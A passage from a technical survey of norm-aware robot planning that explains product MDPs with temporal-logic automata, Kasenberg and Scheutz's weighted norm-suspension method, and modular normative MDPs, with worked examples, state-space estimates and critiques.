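Under this version of the norm, a robot that has knocked once can come and go from then on. If the household wants a new knock for every visit, the automaton needs a fourth state, "inside after knocking", from which it returns to "not knocked" when the robot leaves. Without that state, it can't distinguish a robot that has knocked but not yet entered from one that has come back out and must knock again. A small change in what a norm requires can therefore change how much of the past the robot has to track.

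### The product MDP

To plan with the automaton, the designer combines it with the original MDP to form a product MDP. Control engineers used this construction before Kasenberg and Scheutz applied it to norms. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011), for instance, expresses a controlled system's requirements in LTL and represents them with Rabin automata.

The designer first pairs every physical state with every automaton state. The route through the bedroom has six physical states: the start, the door, knocking, the bedroom, the far side and delivery. With three automaton states, this makes 18 pairs, not counting the route around the bedroom. The robot can reach only ten of them if it does not turn back. For example, it cannot be in the bedroom while the automaton is in "not knocked", because entering changes the automaton's state.

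Next, both parts of the pair move together. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the original probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, $L(s')$ is the set of labels of $s'$, and $\delta$ is the automaton's table, then

$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The physical state changes with its usual probabilities, and the automaton updates its state in response. Because the automaton is deterministic, each physical outcome leads to exactly one pair of physical and automaton states, so the result is still an MDP.

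The planner then solves the larger model. Suppose the household keeps the rewards from before and always applies a penalty of 10 when the automaton enters "violated". Entering without knocking is worth 20 − 4 − 10 = 6. Knocking first takes two more steps and is worth 20 − 6 = 14, while the way round is still worth 12. Value iteration therefore selects "knock" for the pair (door, not knocked) and "enter" for the pair (door, knocked).

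The robot's sensors detect only physical states, so to carry out this policy in a house, it runs the automaton alongside, updates it after every step, and looks up the action for the current pair of physical and automaton states. It now takes different actions in the same state of the original MDP depending on its history. According to *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013), the policy translated to the original MDP in this way satisfies the formula with the same probability that the automaton accepts a run in the product.

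Methods in this tradition often leave out rewards and look for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz start from one such method, which Ding, Smith, Belta and Rus published in 2011. The planner searches the product for regions where the robot can stay forever while meeting the Fin and Inf conditions. Once inside, the robot can guarantee that it satisfies the formula, so the highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of these regions. The planner finds this probability by solving a linear program.

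This method needs the transition probabilities in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) considers a robot that has neither these probabilities nor reliable labels for its surroundings, and must learn its policy by interacting with its environment. The paper uses a different kind of automaton and gives an example in which no deterministic policy over the standard product completes the task, so pairing states with an automaton does not always give a robot all the memory it needs.

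### When no policy satisfies every norm

Maximising probability also has a problem that better automata do not solve. With only the knocking norm, the robot has no reason to move, because staying at the start forever satisfies the norm with probability 1. The designer could add F*delivered*, "deliver the parcel eventually", and have the planner maximise the probability of satisfying both formulas. This works as long as the robot has some chance of satisfying both.

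Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Stochastic Planning with Conflicting Temporal Logic Goals*, show what happens otherwise with a simulated cleaning robot. It has two goals, each with a weight for its importance:

$$\langle 1.0,\ \mathsf{G}(\mathsf{X}(vacuum)\,\mathsf{U}\,roomClean)\rangle,\qquad \langle 2.0,\ \mathsf{G}(\neg batteryDead)\rangle$$

One norm requires a robot to vacuum at every step until the room is clean, and another requires it never to let its battery die. Vacuuming up one unit of dirt uses two units of charge. A robot with 12 units of charge and 10 units of dirt to remove cannot keep vacuuming until the room is clean without running out of charge, so its probability of satisfying both norms is zero under every policy. All policies are then equally good by this measure, including one that drains the battery without cleaning anything. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict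 as a situation in which the highest achievable probability of satisfying every norm is zero.

The same measure can also give poor results when that probability is merely small. One plan might satisfy both goals once in a thousand attempts and otherwise leave the battery dead, while another always interrupts the cleaning for a few minutes to recharge. Maximising the probability selects the first plan, although a household would presumably prefer the second.

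When a robot's goals conflict, Kasenberg and Scheutz want it to satisfy as many as it can, give priority to the more important ones, and neglect any goal it has to for as short a time as possible. They presented the method for goals in 2017 and suggested that it could also handle moral and social norms. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, published in 2018, applies it to norms.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

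In the revised model, the robot also chooses at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton moves as usual and the robot receives no penalty. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not occurred, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

Suppose the parcel robot enters the bedroom without knocking. If it leaves the knocking norm in force at that step, the automaton moves permanently to "violated", and nothing the robot does later can satisfy the norm. If it suspends the norm for the one step it spends in the bedroom, the automaton stays in "not knocked", so the norm applies again when the robot leaves and can affect its next visit. Freezing the automaton in this way gives the robot a reason to return to compliance after a lapse, which a permanent "violated" state does not.

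The violation cost of a trajectory $\tau$ for a norm $\varphi$ is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to leave out for the rest to satisfy the norm:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau)=\min_{J}\sum_{t\in J}\gamma^{t}\quad\text{such that } \tau \text{ without the steps in } J \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

A trajectory that satisfies the norm has a violation score of zero. For several norms with weights $w_i$, the total score is $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_i}(\tau)$, and the robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total.

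As Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, explains, the lowest achievable cost depends on history in the original MDP but only on the current state in the product MDP. Value iteration can therefore compute it. Let $q=(q_1,\dots,q_n)$ be the states of the automata for $n$ norms, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the robot suspends norm $i$ and 0 if it keeps it. Then

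$$V(s,q)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{z\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i z_i+\gamma V(s',q')\Big]$$

where $q'_i=q_i$ if $z_i=1$ and $q'_i=\delta_i(q_i,L(s'))$ if $z_i=0$. The equation has almost the same form as ordinary value iteration, with costs to minimise in place of rewards to maximise. The second minimum comes after the sum over outcomes because the robot sees where it has ended up before it decides what to suspend.

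For some pairs of physical and automaton states, no later suspensions can bring the automata back to an accepting run. The planner assigns these pairs the maximum cost, $\sum_i w_i/(1-\gamma)$, which is the cost of suspending every norm forever.

Within the regions where the robot can keep satisfying the Fin and Inf conditions, the lowest-penalty actions may never take it to a state that its automata have to visit infinitely often. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore have the robot usually choose a lowest-penalty action but occasionally pick a random one that keeps it inside the region. This preserves the logical guarantee, but people in a household may dislike the occasional random actions.

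Suspending the norms changes only the robot's records, not the house, so the robot can revise its decisions later. After every step, it lists the automaton states it could be in under different past choices, with the lowest-penalty way of reaching each. It then continues from the state with the lowest sum of past and expected future penalties. The robot keeps this list from step to step, so it does not have to go through its whole history again.

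This revision matters when something goes wrong. Take the norm G(*unlock* → F*lock*), which requires the robot to lock the front door at some point after unlocking it. The robot unlocks the door at step 5, planning to lock it again, but then the key snaps. If the norm still applied to step 5, the robot's automaton would require the door to be locked, which is now impossible. The robot therefore reclassifies step 5 as suspended. With a discount factor of 0.99, this incurs a penalty of $0.99^5 w \approx 0.95w$, and the automaton no longer requires the door to be locked.

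### The task as a norm

The cleaning robot's job, vacuuming, appears in the same list as the rule about the battery, with a weight and a formula. The method uses no reward function. Kasenberg and Scheutz object that reward functions, besides having difficulty with norms about time, can be tedious to get right. A designer can still combine the method with a reward, but the formulas take priority over it.

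This differs from the models of Fagundes and colleagues, in which the task provides rewards and a sanction reduces them. Here the robot compares costs of one kind, and doing its job badly is another violation. The designer therefore has to be careful about how the task formula deals with time. F*delivered* is satisfied whether the parcel arrives in a minute or in a year, so it gives the robot no reason to hurry. G*delivered*, "the parcel is delivered at every step", does give it a reason. The robot cannot satisfy this formula before delivery, so it has to suspend it at every step until then, and each suspension adds to the cost.

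If G*delivered* has a weight of 1, the robot incurs a penalty of about 1 per step, much as it did under the original reward function. With little discounting, going through the bedroom without knocking incurs a total penalty of about 4 plus the weight of the knocking norm, knocking first incurs about 6, and going round incurs about 8. The robot therefore knocks if the norm's weight is above roughly 2 and enters without knocking if it is below. The formulas show what the robot is trading off, but its choice still depends on the weights, which the designer has to supply.

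### What the violation cost counts

The method measures how bad a violation is by its length. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this their critical assumption and concede that it is probably false of real moral norms, although they believe the method could accommodate other measures. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, criticises the same assumption as restrictive. The weights partly address this, since a step that breaks an important norm counts more than one that breaks a trivial norm. But within one norm, only the number of omitted steps and their timing matter.

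This is an odd measure for the knocking norm, because the sudden entry is what bothers a sleeper, yet a robot that barges in and stays for five steps receives about five times the penalty of one that passes through in a single step. If the robot could also knock from the inside, it could barge in and then knock to stop the penalty, because the formula does not specify where the robot must knock. Adding "while outside" to the formula would close this loophole.

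The broken key shows the opposite problem. The front door stays unlocked all night, but leaving out a single step is enough to satisfy the norm, so the robot is penalized for only one step. If the household had written "the door is locked at every step of the night", the robot would be penalized for each step until morning. Both sentences express roughly the same wish, and the robot would ordinarily follow both, but the penalties for failure differ greatly. A designer who compares weights without checking how each formula counts steps could therefore give the robot unintended priorities.

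Discounting also distorts the robot's choices by making later violations count for less. Kasenberg and Scheutz discount because a robot that violates a norm forever would otherwise have an infinite total penalty, and they could not compare two such robots. In their 2017 demonstrations, they set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a violation 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A robot with a choice would therefore delay its violations. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave open whether it is reasonable to discount distant violations at all.

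### The simulated vacuum cleaner

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method only in simulation, with known transition probabilities. In the 2017 version of the vacuum domain, called CleaningWorld, the state records the amount of dirt and the battery level. The robot can vacuum, dock with its charger, undock or wait. Waiting charges the battery while the robot is docked and otherwise drains it by one unit. Once the battery is dead, the only available action is to remain dead.

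Given both goals, the robot vacuumed until it had to charge, docked, recharged a little and undocked, repeating this cycle until the room was clean. This is sensible behaviour in a case where plain probability maximisation gives no guidance. During each charging break, the robot suspends the vacuuming goal for a few steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step.

The robot behaved the same way when Kasenberg and Scheutz removed the battery goal and left only the vacuuming goal. A robot with a dead battery can never vacuum again, and suspending the vacuuming goal forever incurs a penalty of up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, far more than a short break does. Kasenberg and Scheutz take this as evidence that the method can determine when to neglect a goal temporarily in order to achieve it later. This result is useful, but it also means that the battery goal and its weight of 2.0 did not affect the observed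 behaviour. The example therefore provides little evidence of how well the method balances one norm against another.

Their second domain tests this more directly. An agent in a grid of six cells has to get to a goal cell as quickly as possible, and a "bad" cell lies in the way. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. The task is expressed as the norm G(*inGoalState*), with a weight of 1. As with G*delivered* above, the agent has to suspend this norm until it reaches the goal. The other norm is to stay out of the bad cell.

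When both weights were 1, the agent went straight through the bad cell. In the best case, this meant suspending both norms for one step, at a cost of 2, while going round meant suspending the task for three steps, at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. When the bad-cell norm had a weight of 5, the direct route cost at least 6, so the agent went round. Based on these best-case figures, the agent switches routes at a weight of about 1.97, although failed moves will shift the exact point. When a move failed, the agent kept heading for the goal from wherever it had landed. The result is about planning, because the algorithm computes the policy from a complete model, although the paper describes the agent as using reinforcement learning.

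In their 2018 paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz returned to the vacuum cleaner, this time with explicit norms. They ran four scenarios and concluded that the robot behaved reasonably and conformed to the norms in all of them. They present the implementation as a proof of concept. They relied on their own judgement to assess the results, and Kasenberg writes that the behaviour in every simulated domain matched the group's intuition about what was right, given the norms and their weights. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm does what its designers intended, but it does not establish that other people would agree with the robot's priorities, or that designers could predict its behaviour in a house with dozens of norms.

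Kasenberg and Scheutz credit Reyes Castro, Tumova, Lahijanian and their colleagues with earlier versions of the idea of letting an automaton skip steps for a penalty. Those versions handled finite sequences in deterministic environments, and Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea to infinite sequences and uncertain outcomes. In a later paper, *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe the method as the first to deal with norm conflicts by minimising the summed weights of violated norms, but they add that it and its successors were "only feasible in small domains".

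The demonstrations come without running times or state counts, but their size can be roughly estimated from the definitions. The six-cell grid needs one extra starting state so that the agent can decide, before its first move, whether to suspend a norm. With a two-state automaton for each of the two norms, the product has 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 states. In each state, the agent chooses one of four moves and whether to keep or suspend each norm, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combined actions. Each additional norm at least doubles both numbers if its automaton has two or more states.

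## How the state space grows, and splitting it into modules

A planner that tracks each of $n$ norms with its own automaton may need as many as

$$|S|\times|Q_1|\times|Q_2|\times\cdots\times|Q_n|$$

states, where $|S|$ is the number of physical states and $|Q_i|$ is the number of states in the automaton for norm $i$. Take a house with 1,000 physical states, which is not many, since a robot that distinguishes 250 positions and four headings already has that number. If every norm needs a three-state automaton, like the one for knocking, each new norm triples the product. It also doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations, because the robot makes that choice for every norm at every step.

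| Norms | Product states, at most | Keep-or-suspend combinations | Memory for the values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 kB |
| 5 | 243,000 | 32 | 2 MB |
| 10 | 59 million | 1,024 | 472 MB |
| 15 | 14 billion | 32,768 | 115 GB |
| 20 | 3.5 trillion | 1,048,576 | 28 TB |

The last column allows 8 bytes for the value of each state and nothing for the transition probabilities, which usually take up more.

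Computing time becomes a limit before memory does. With ten norms and four possible moves, the robot has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 combined actions in every state, so one sweep of value iteration covers about 242 billion combinations of state and action. A computer that checks 100 million of them per second needs 40 minutes per sweep. With a discount factor of 0.99, each sweep is only guaranteed to reduce the remaining error by 1%. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size can therefore take about 460 sweeps, or almost two weeks.

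Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and that it soon becomes intractable for moderately sized sets. In their largest test, which had four norms, they halved the robot's battery capacity to 5 units and stopped the simulated person from making new messes. They say they did this for simplicity, but both changes also shrink the state space.

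The figures in the table are upper bounds. The robot cannot reach every combination, and a program that builds the product outward from the starting state never creates the unreachable ones. How much this saves depends on how long the robot has to remember what it did under each norm. Suppose the house has ten bedrooms, each with its own knocking norm. The robot can knock at some doors, barge in at others and leave the rest alone, so it may stand in the hallway with any of the 59,049 combinations of automaton states, and the program saves very little. Suppose instead that each automaton returns to its starting state when the robot leaves the bedroom and its doorway. Only one automaton at a time can then be in any other state, so each physical state occurs with at most three combinations, and the robot can reach no more than 3,000 pairs.

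### Norms that need new variables

A norm that attaches a fixed penalty to a state does not enlarge the model at all. Under the 2014 definition of Fagundes and colleagues, the violating states and the states to which an enforcer moves offenders are all in the model already. A planner can fold the penalty and the forced move into the original MDP before it computes anything. The expected penalty lowers the reward for arriving in a violating state, and the forced move changes the transition probabilities. For a single norm $q$, the new probabilities are

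$$T'(s,a,s'')=\big(1-D(q,s'')\big)\,T(s,a,s'')+\sum_{s':\,\varphi(s')=s''}D(q,s')\,T(s,a,s')$$

Here $D$ is the detection probability, which counts as zero in states that do not violate the norm. The enforcer moves an agent caught in $s'$ to the state $\varphi(s')$. The first term is the probability of arriving in $s''$ and staying there. The sum adds the probability that the enforcer catches the agent somewhere and moves it to $s''$. The formula changes the transition probabilities but not the set of states. Twenty such norms over 1,000 states require at most 20,000 penalties, which the planner adds up once.

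The state must include the facts that a norm refers to. If it doesn't already show whether anyone is asleep, adding that variable doubles the 1,000 states to 2,000. Ten norms about sleeping people can share that variable. But if the household can switch ten norms on and off independently, the state needs a separate yes-or-no variable for each, which increases the original 1,000 states to 1,024,000.

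Memory enlarges the state space for the same reason, and sanctions can require it as well as norms. If the household fines the robot for its first two offences and confines it to a cupboard for the third, the state has to record the number of offences so far. The 2010 model of Fagundes and colleagues adds one copy of the MDP per norm, so its state space grows only linearly, and twenty norms need 21 MDPs, or 21,000 states. Representing every combination of reactions as well would take a copy for every subset of the twenty norms, or more than a billion states.

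Kasenberg and Scheutz use automata even for norms that need no memory. The automaton for G(*asleep* → ¬*in*), the original bedroom norm, has two states, "intact" and "violated". Suspending the norm for a step in the bedroom incurs a penalty of $w$, which is less than the penalty for moving permanently to "violated". The robot therefore never enters "violated" and incurs $w$ for each violating step. A fixed penalty of $w$ on the violating states gives the same result without an automaton or the choice to suspend the norm.

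The six-cell grid from the previous section is an extreme case. The agent can check both norms from its current cell, so an MDP with six states and four moves would have been enough, instead of 28 states and 16 combined actions. Suppose a household has ten norms, of which three need a three-state automaton and seven need only a penalty. Dropping the seven unnecessary automata reduces the upper bound from about 3.5 million product states to 27,000, and the number of keep-or-suspend combinations from 1,024 to 8.

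### The dispute over the earlier model

The Carnegie Mellon group designed its model to avoid the state-space growth that it attributed to Fagundes's model. In 2018, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues wrote that the 2016 version of Fagundes's model includes the full set of norms in the state space, and that this leads to a combinatorial explosion. But in his thesis a year later, Krishnamoorthy wrote that the same model reasons about the norms before run time and then excludes them, so that only the sanctions remain in the states. In the next subsection, he repeated the claim that the model embeds the whole norm set in the states.

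These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a model that keeps only the sanctions has no norm variables to enlarge the state space. The work published by Fagundes and his co-authors fits the sanctions-only description. The 2014 definitions, including the one by Meneguzzi and colleagues, add no norm variable to the state, and the 2016 summary by Fagundes and colleagues mentions none. The charge of combinatorial explosion therefore seems wrong for norms that an enforcer can check from the current state. It would be fair for norms that require memory, because the designer would have to add that memory to the state by hand.

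Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also object that adding or removing any norm means recalculating the full model, which takes a great deal of computation. The agent does need a new policy, but with 1,000 states it can compute one in a short run of value iteration. The recalculation takes a lot of computation only if something else has already made the state space huge.

Their remaining objection is that a forced move to a fixed state could trap the agent in a loop. For example, the parcel robot would never deliver anything if it kept trying the bedroom and the household always caught it there and carried it back to the start. But the planner's transition probabilities include the forced move, so its policy is to go around the bedroom. The robot is trapped only if every route breaks the norm and the household catches every violation, and then no planner could deliver the parcel.

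A better argument in the thesis is that Fagundes's model treats the norms as fixed at design time. The rules for a robot that works in a house for years will come and go, some of them several times a day.

### One MDP for each set of active norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that later work might reduce the complexity by predicting which subsets of norms are likely to be relevant. In a 2018 paper, Krishnamoorthy, Luo, Lewis and Sycara introduced the modular normative MDP, which applies a similar idea. They assume that the context determines which norms are active, so a robot rarely has to consider many at once. To support this assumption, they cite experiments by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, who found that the norms people apply differ markedly between contexts.

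A norm in this model has eight entries, but a designer can leave out any that a domain does not need. Some of the letters had other meanings in earlier models.

| Entry | Meaning | Bedroom norm |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | Modality | Prohibition |
| $\Sigma$ | States in which the norm applies | The house |
| $\varphi_n$ | What the norm obliges, prohibits or permits | Being in the bedroom |
| $\varphi_a$ | Activation condition | Someone falls asleep there |
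| $\varphi_d$ | Deactivation condition | The sleeper wakes |
| $\sigma$ | Sanction | Penalty of 10 |
| $\delta$ | Authority that issued the norm | The household |
| $\pi$ | Priority, with 1 the highest | 2 |

A sanction can restrict later actions as well as impose a penalty. For example, a driver who commits a moving violation may pay a fine and lose their licence.

The designer starts with a domain MDP, which contains the task and no norms. Before the robot moves, a program then works through every possible subset of the norms:

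1. It checks whether the norms in the subset have overlapping domains, meaning that at least one state exists in which all of them apply. If not, it skips the subset.
2. It removes any norm that conflicts with one of higher priority.
3. It adds the penalties of the remaining norms to the task reward and stores the result as a module.
4. It computes a policy for the module, for example by value iteration.

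If $R_0$ is the task reward and $B_N$ is the total penalty, a negative number, for the set of norms $N$, the reward in the module for $N$ is

$$R_N(s,a,s')=R_0(s,a,s')+B_N(s,a,s')$$

At each step, the robot determines which norms are active, retrieves the module for exactly that set, and takes the action that the module's policy gives for its current state. The parcel robot needs only two modules. When nobody is asleep, it uses the domain MDP and goes through the bedroom. When someone is asleep, it uses the module with the penalty and goes around it.

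For a single norm, this saves nothing. Two modules of 1,000 states hold as many values as one model of 2,000 states with an extra variable for whether the norm is active. The saving comes from combinations that never occur. Twenty norms have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, but if no more than two are ever active together, the robot needs only

$$1+20+\frac{20\times 19}{2}=211$$

modules, which are the domain MDP, one module for each norm and one for each pair. With 1,000 states each, they have 211,000 states in total, compared with more than a billion for a model that includes an on-off variable for every norm. If up to three norms can be active together, the number of modules rises to 1,351, and with four it rises to 6,196.

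Modules also make it easier to change the norms. Under the two-norm limit, a twenty-first norm requires 21 new modules, one for the norm alone and 20 that pair it with each existing norm. The existing 211 modules stay as they are. In the full normative MDP, the group's name for the version with all the norms in the state, adding a norm would double the number of states and require a completely new policy.

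The contents of a module are less clear than this account suggests. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues describe a module as the domain MDP with the active norms added to its state space, but their algorithm returns an MDP with the original states, actions and transitions and a new reward function. If the algorithm is complete as written, even the module for all 20 norms has only 1,000 states, and the robot could solve it about as quickly as the domain MDP, so there would be no explosion to avoid. But their measured computing times do explode, and their description of the experiments gives each norm its own state and action variables, so the implementation presumably included norm variables in the states.

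The unchanged transitions also do not fit their statement that the modules account for sanctions that change which states can follow. Krishnamoorthy's example is a reckless driver whom the police arrest and jail, which adds a new branch to the MDP. A module needs its own transitions to represent that branch.

### What a module leaves out

Each module plans as if its own norms will stay in force and no others will ever come into force. One advantage is that nobody has to estimate how likely a sleeper is to wake at each step, as they would for a model with a variable for the norm's status.

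The disadvantage is that the robot cannot plan to change a norm's status. Suppose a designer uses modules to implement the knocking norm as a prohibition on entering the bedroom that is active until the robot knocks. At the start, the robot retrieves the module that contains the prohibition. In this module, entering the bedroom incurs a penalty of 10 even if the robot knocks first, because the module's states do not record the knock. Knocking would therefore use two steps without removing the penalty, so the robot goes round and earns 12. With the product MDP, it knocks, goes through the bedroom and earns 14.

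The robot also fails to wait when waiting would be better. If the sleeper wakes at each step with probability 0.5 and then stays awake, the robot waits outside the door for at most two steps on average, and going through is then worth at least 14. In the module for an occupied bedroom, the sleeper never wakes, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

### Trials with random norms and simulated traffic

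Krishnamoorthy and colleagues compared modules with the full normative MDP in 50 random trials. They generated domain MDPs with random transitions and sparse rewards, then added varying numbers of norms, each with a fixed number of randomly chosen state and action variables. They used random rather than hand-made structures so that no particular arrangement of norms would bias the comparison. They computed the policies with both value iteration and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which improves a policy in small steps that keep each version close to the last, to check that the results did not depend on one algorithm.

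The time to compute the modules grew as a power of the number of norms, with an exponent equal to the largest number of norms that could interact. This agrees with the count above. If no more than two norms interact, going from 20 norms to 40 raises the number of modules about fourfold, from 211 to 821. The time to compute the full model grew exponentially, and the group could not compute it for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 GB of memory. That limit depends on the hardware and the program, but better hardware would not raise it much. If memory is the constraint and each norm adds one yes-or-no variable, doubling the memory makes room for one more norm.

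Both normative models received less reward as the number of norms increased, which Krishnamoorthy and colleagues attribute to longer routes to the goal. The modules received somewhat less than the full model, possibly because of loops. A policy from the domain MDP, which ignores norms, did far worse because of penalties.

These trials show that modules need much less computation than a model that has variables for every norm. Fagundes's model was not the baseline, so the trials do not show the same saving over it. The group could compare rewards with the full model only for up to 20 norms, so the trials also do not show whether the loss of reward stays small for the larger sets that modules are meant to handle. Random norms may also overlap differently from norms in a house, where many rules apply to the same rooms and people.

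In the traffic simulations, an agent drives from a start to a goal across a map with four parallel highways, H1 to H4. The state consists of the agent's position and heading. Some norms prescribe a direction on each highway, and others set speed limits or require a stop at a sign. When direction and speed norms applied, the agent drove fast until it reached H3, slowed to the limit there and continued to the goal. On H3 it used a module for two norms, because the direction norm and the speed limit both apply there. When the group added a stop sign on H1, the agent stopped at it, according to Krishnamoorthy.

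In another scenario, the group added a hospital emergency that held in every state. An accompanying norm permitted the agent to drive fast anywhere and ignore the stop sign, and it had a higher priority than the norms it contradicted. The agent then disregarded those norms and took the quickest route. This shows that the software applies priorities as intended, but the designers decided that an emergency should outrank a stop sign.

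The fourth scenario had only the direction norms and should have been the simplest. The agent drove towards H2, had to turn back because of the direction norm there, and then reached the goal via H3. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues explain that the module for H3 contains no information about the direction norm on H2. The thesis mentions four scenarios but describes only the other three.

### Loops between modules

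In that scenario the agent lost some time but arrived. Switching between modules can also keep a robot from arriving at all. Suppose the parcel robot is now free to turn back and can detect the sleeper only from the bedroom door, so the bedroom norm is active at the door and in the bedroom but not at the start.

No norm is active at the start, so the robot uses the domain MDP and takes one step to the door. The norm becomes active there, and the robot switches to the module with the penalty. Continuing through the bedroom is now worth 20 − 3 − 10 = 7. Returning to the start and going round takes nine steps and is worth 20 − 9 = 11, so the robot returns. The norm is no longer active there, so the robot switches back to the domain MDP and heads for the door again. It can repeat this forever, losing 1 per step, even though each module's policy is optimal for the norms in that module.

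Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot detect loops by checking for a repeated state-action pair. When it finds one, it combines the norms from all the states in the loop and follows the policy of the module for the combined set, which they call a higher-order module. They state that this guarantees the robot will not fall into the same loop again, because the policy is optimal over the whole sequence of states and leads towards the goal. For the parcel robot, the combined set contains only the bedroom norm, and the module for that norm gives the right action at the start, which is to go round.

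The guarantee holds if the robot keeps using this module until it has delivered the parcel, but Krishnamoorthy and colleagues do not specify how long it should do so. If it returns to its usual procedure after leaving the two looping states, it uses the domain MDP again after its first step on the way round. In that model, going on takes seven more steps, while turning back and going through the bedroom takes five, so the robot turns back. It then enters a new loop between the start and the state one step along. No norm is active in either state, so combining their norms yields the domain MDP, which sends the robot back to the bedroom door.

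Elsewhere in the text, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot look one step ahead for norms that its most promising moves would activate. This would make the robot go round from the start, but it could still turn back after the first step, because that move would return it to the start, where no norm applies. A designer could prevent both loops by keeping the robot in the higher-order module until it reaches the goal. The robot would then keep acting on norms that might no longer be in force, so the designer would also need a rule for letting it leave the module when the household changes something.

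The necessary module may not exist. The algorithm builds modules only for norms with overlapping domains, but norms can create a loop because their domains are next to each other without overlapping. No state is on both H2 and H3, so the algorithm would skip the combination of their direction norms, which the agent needed in the fourth traffic scenario. (In their discussion of the traffic example, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues test whether the union of two domains is empty, which would let every pair through, but the algorithm uses the intersection.) A robot with a small domain MDP could compute the missing module when it first needed it, but one with a large domain MDP would have to stop on the road while it did so.

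Even with the right module, the robot may not reach its goal. If every route there breaks a norm whose penalty exceeds the reward for arriving, and standing still carries no penalty, the optimal policy is to stand still. The robot then escapes the loop but does not deliver the parcel, which may be what the household would want.

A simpler solution for the highways would be to put the penalties for all four directions into the reward function of one MDP, much as Fagundes and colleagues did for eight lanes in 2014. This would need no extra states, because the agent's position and heading already show whether it is driving the wrong way. The planner would account for the direction on H2 from the start and would have no modules to switch between. Modules are useful when norms come into force for reasons that the physical state does not show, but splitting up norms that depend only on where the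 agent is creates loops for no benefit.

### When all the norms can be active together

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the modular model becomes the full normative MDP in the worst case, when all the norms interact. With 20 norms that can be active in any combination, the program has to store 1,048,576 modules. At 1,000 states each, these need as much storage as a single model with 20 on-off variables but, unlike that model, cannot plan for changes in the norms' status.

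The preparation can be slow even when few norms interact, because the program checks every subset of norms for overlap. Forty norms have about 1.1 trillion subsets, although only 821 of these need modules if no more than two norms are ever active together. A programmer can avoid most of this work by having the program skip any larger set that contains two norms whose domains do not overlap, because the norms in such a set cannot all share a state.

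Between these extremes, the number of modules depends mainly on norms that apply everywhere but only some of the time, such as the one for the hospital emergency. A norm that is always in force adds no modules, since the designer can include its penalties in every module, but each norm that can switch on or off anywhere doubles the number. If one of the 20 norms is of this kind and no more than two of the other 19 are ever active together, the robot needs 382 modules. With ten such norms and the same limit on the other ten, it needs 57,344.

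## Learning to comply through rewards

All the planners described so far need the transition probabilities. A robot without them has to learn by trial and error, and the usual way to teach it a norm is through its reward. A monitor, a program separate from the learner, checks each of the robot's steps against the norm and adds a penalty for a violation or a bonus for compliance. The robot receives only a number, so it doesn't need a model of the house or the wording of the norm.

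Many such robots learn a table of action values, or Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the robot's current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it knows how. After every step, a standard method called Q-learning corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

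Suppose the parcel robot has learned to deliver in a house where nobody sleeps during the day. At the bedroom door, its estimate for entering is 17 and its estimate for turning back and going round is 11. A night-shift worker then moves in, and the monitor deducts 10 whenever the robot enters while she is asleep. With γ at 1, entering while she sleeps is now worth 7, but the robot has to learn this by doing it. If α is 0.5, its estimate drops to 12 after the first violation and 9.5 after the second, and from then on it turns back. If α is 0.1, it commits nine violations before it starts turning back. These repeated violations are a good reason to train in simulation, as all the researchers in this section did.

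Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards to guide it. The technique began as a way to speed up learning, and Andrew Ng and colleagues identified a form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. In this form, the designer gives each state a score, and the robot receives the discounted change in score from one step to the next. Leaving the best policy unchanged can be a drawback when teaching norms. If the best policy without the norm is to cross the bedroom, this kind of shaping only helps the robot learn to cross it sooner. A norm reward has to be large enough to change which policy is best.

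### One set of norms for a shop and a factory yard

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti generate rewards from norms that mention no particular robot, object or building. They group the norms into an institution, which also lists roles, actions and artifacts (the things and places the actions involve). Their store institution starts with three norms: a buyer must pick up the goods and not something else, must pay at the place for paying, and must get the goods before paying. To apply the institution, a designer supplies a grounding, which links each abstract term to something in a concrete setting.

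| Institution | Shop | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby, a robot | Forky, a robot |
| Get goods | Pick up | Lift |
| Goods | Battery | Box |
| Pay | Transfer money | Leave the box |
| Place for paying | Cash register | Container hatch |

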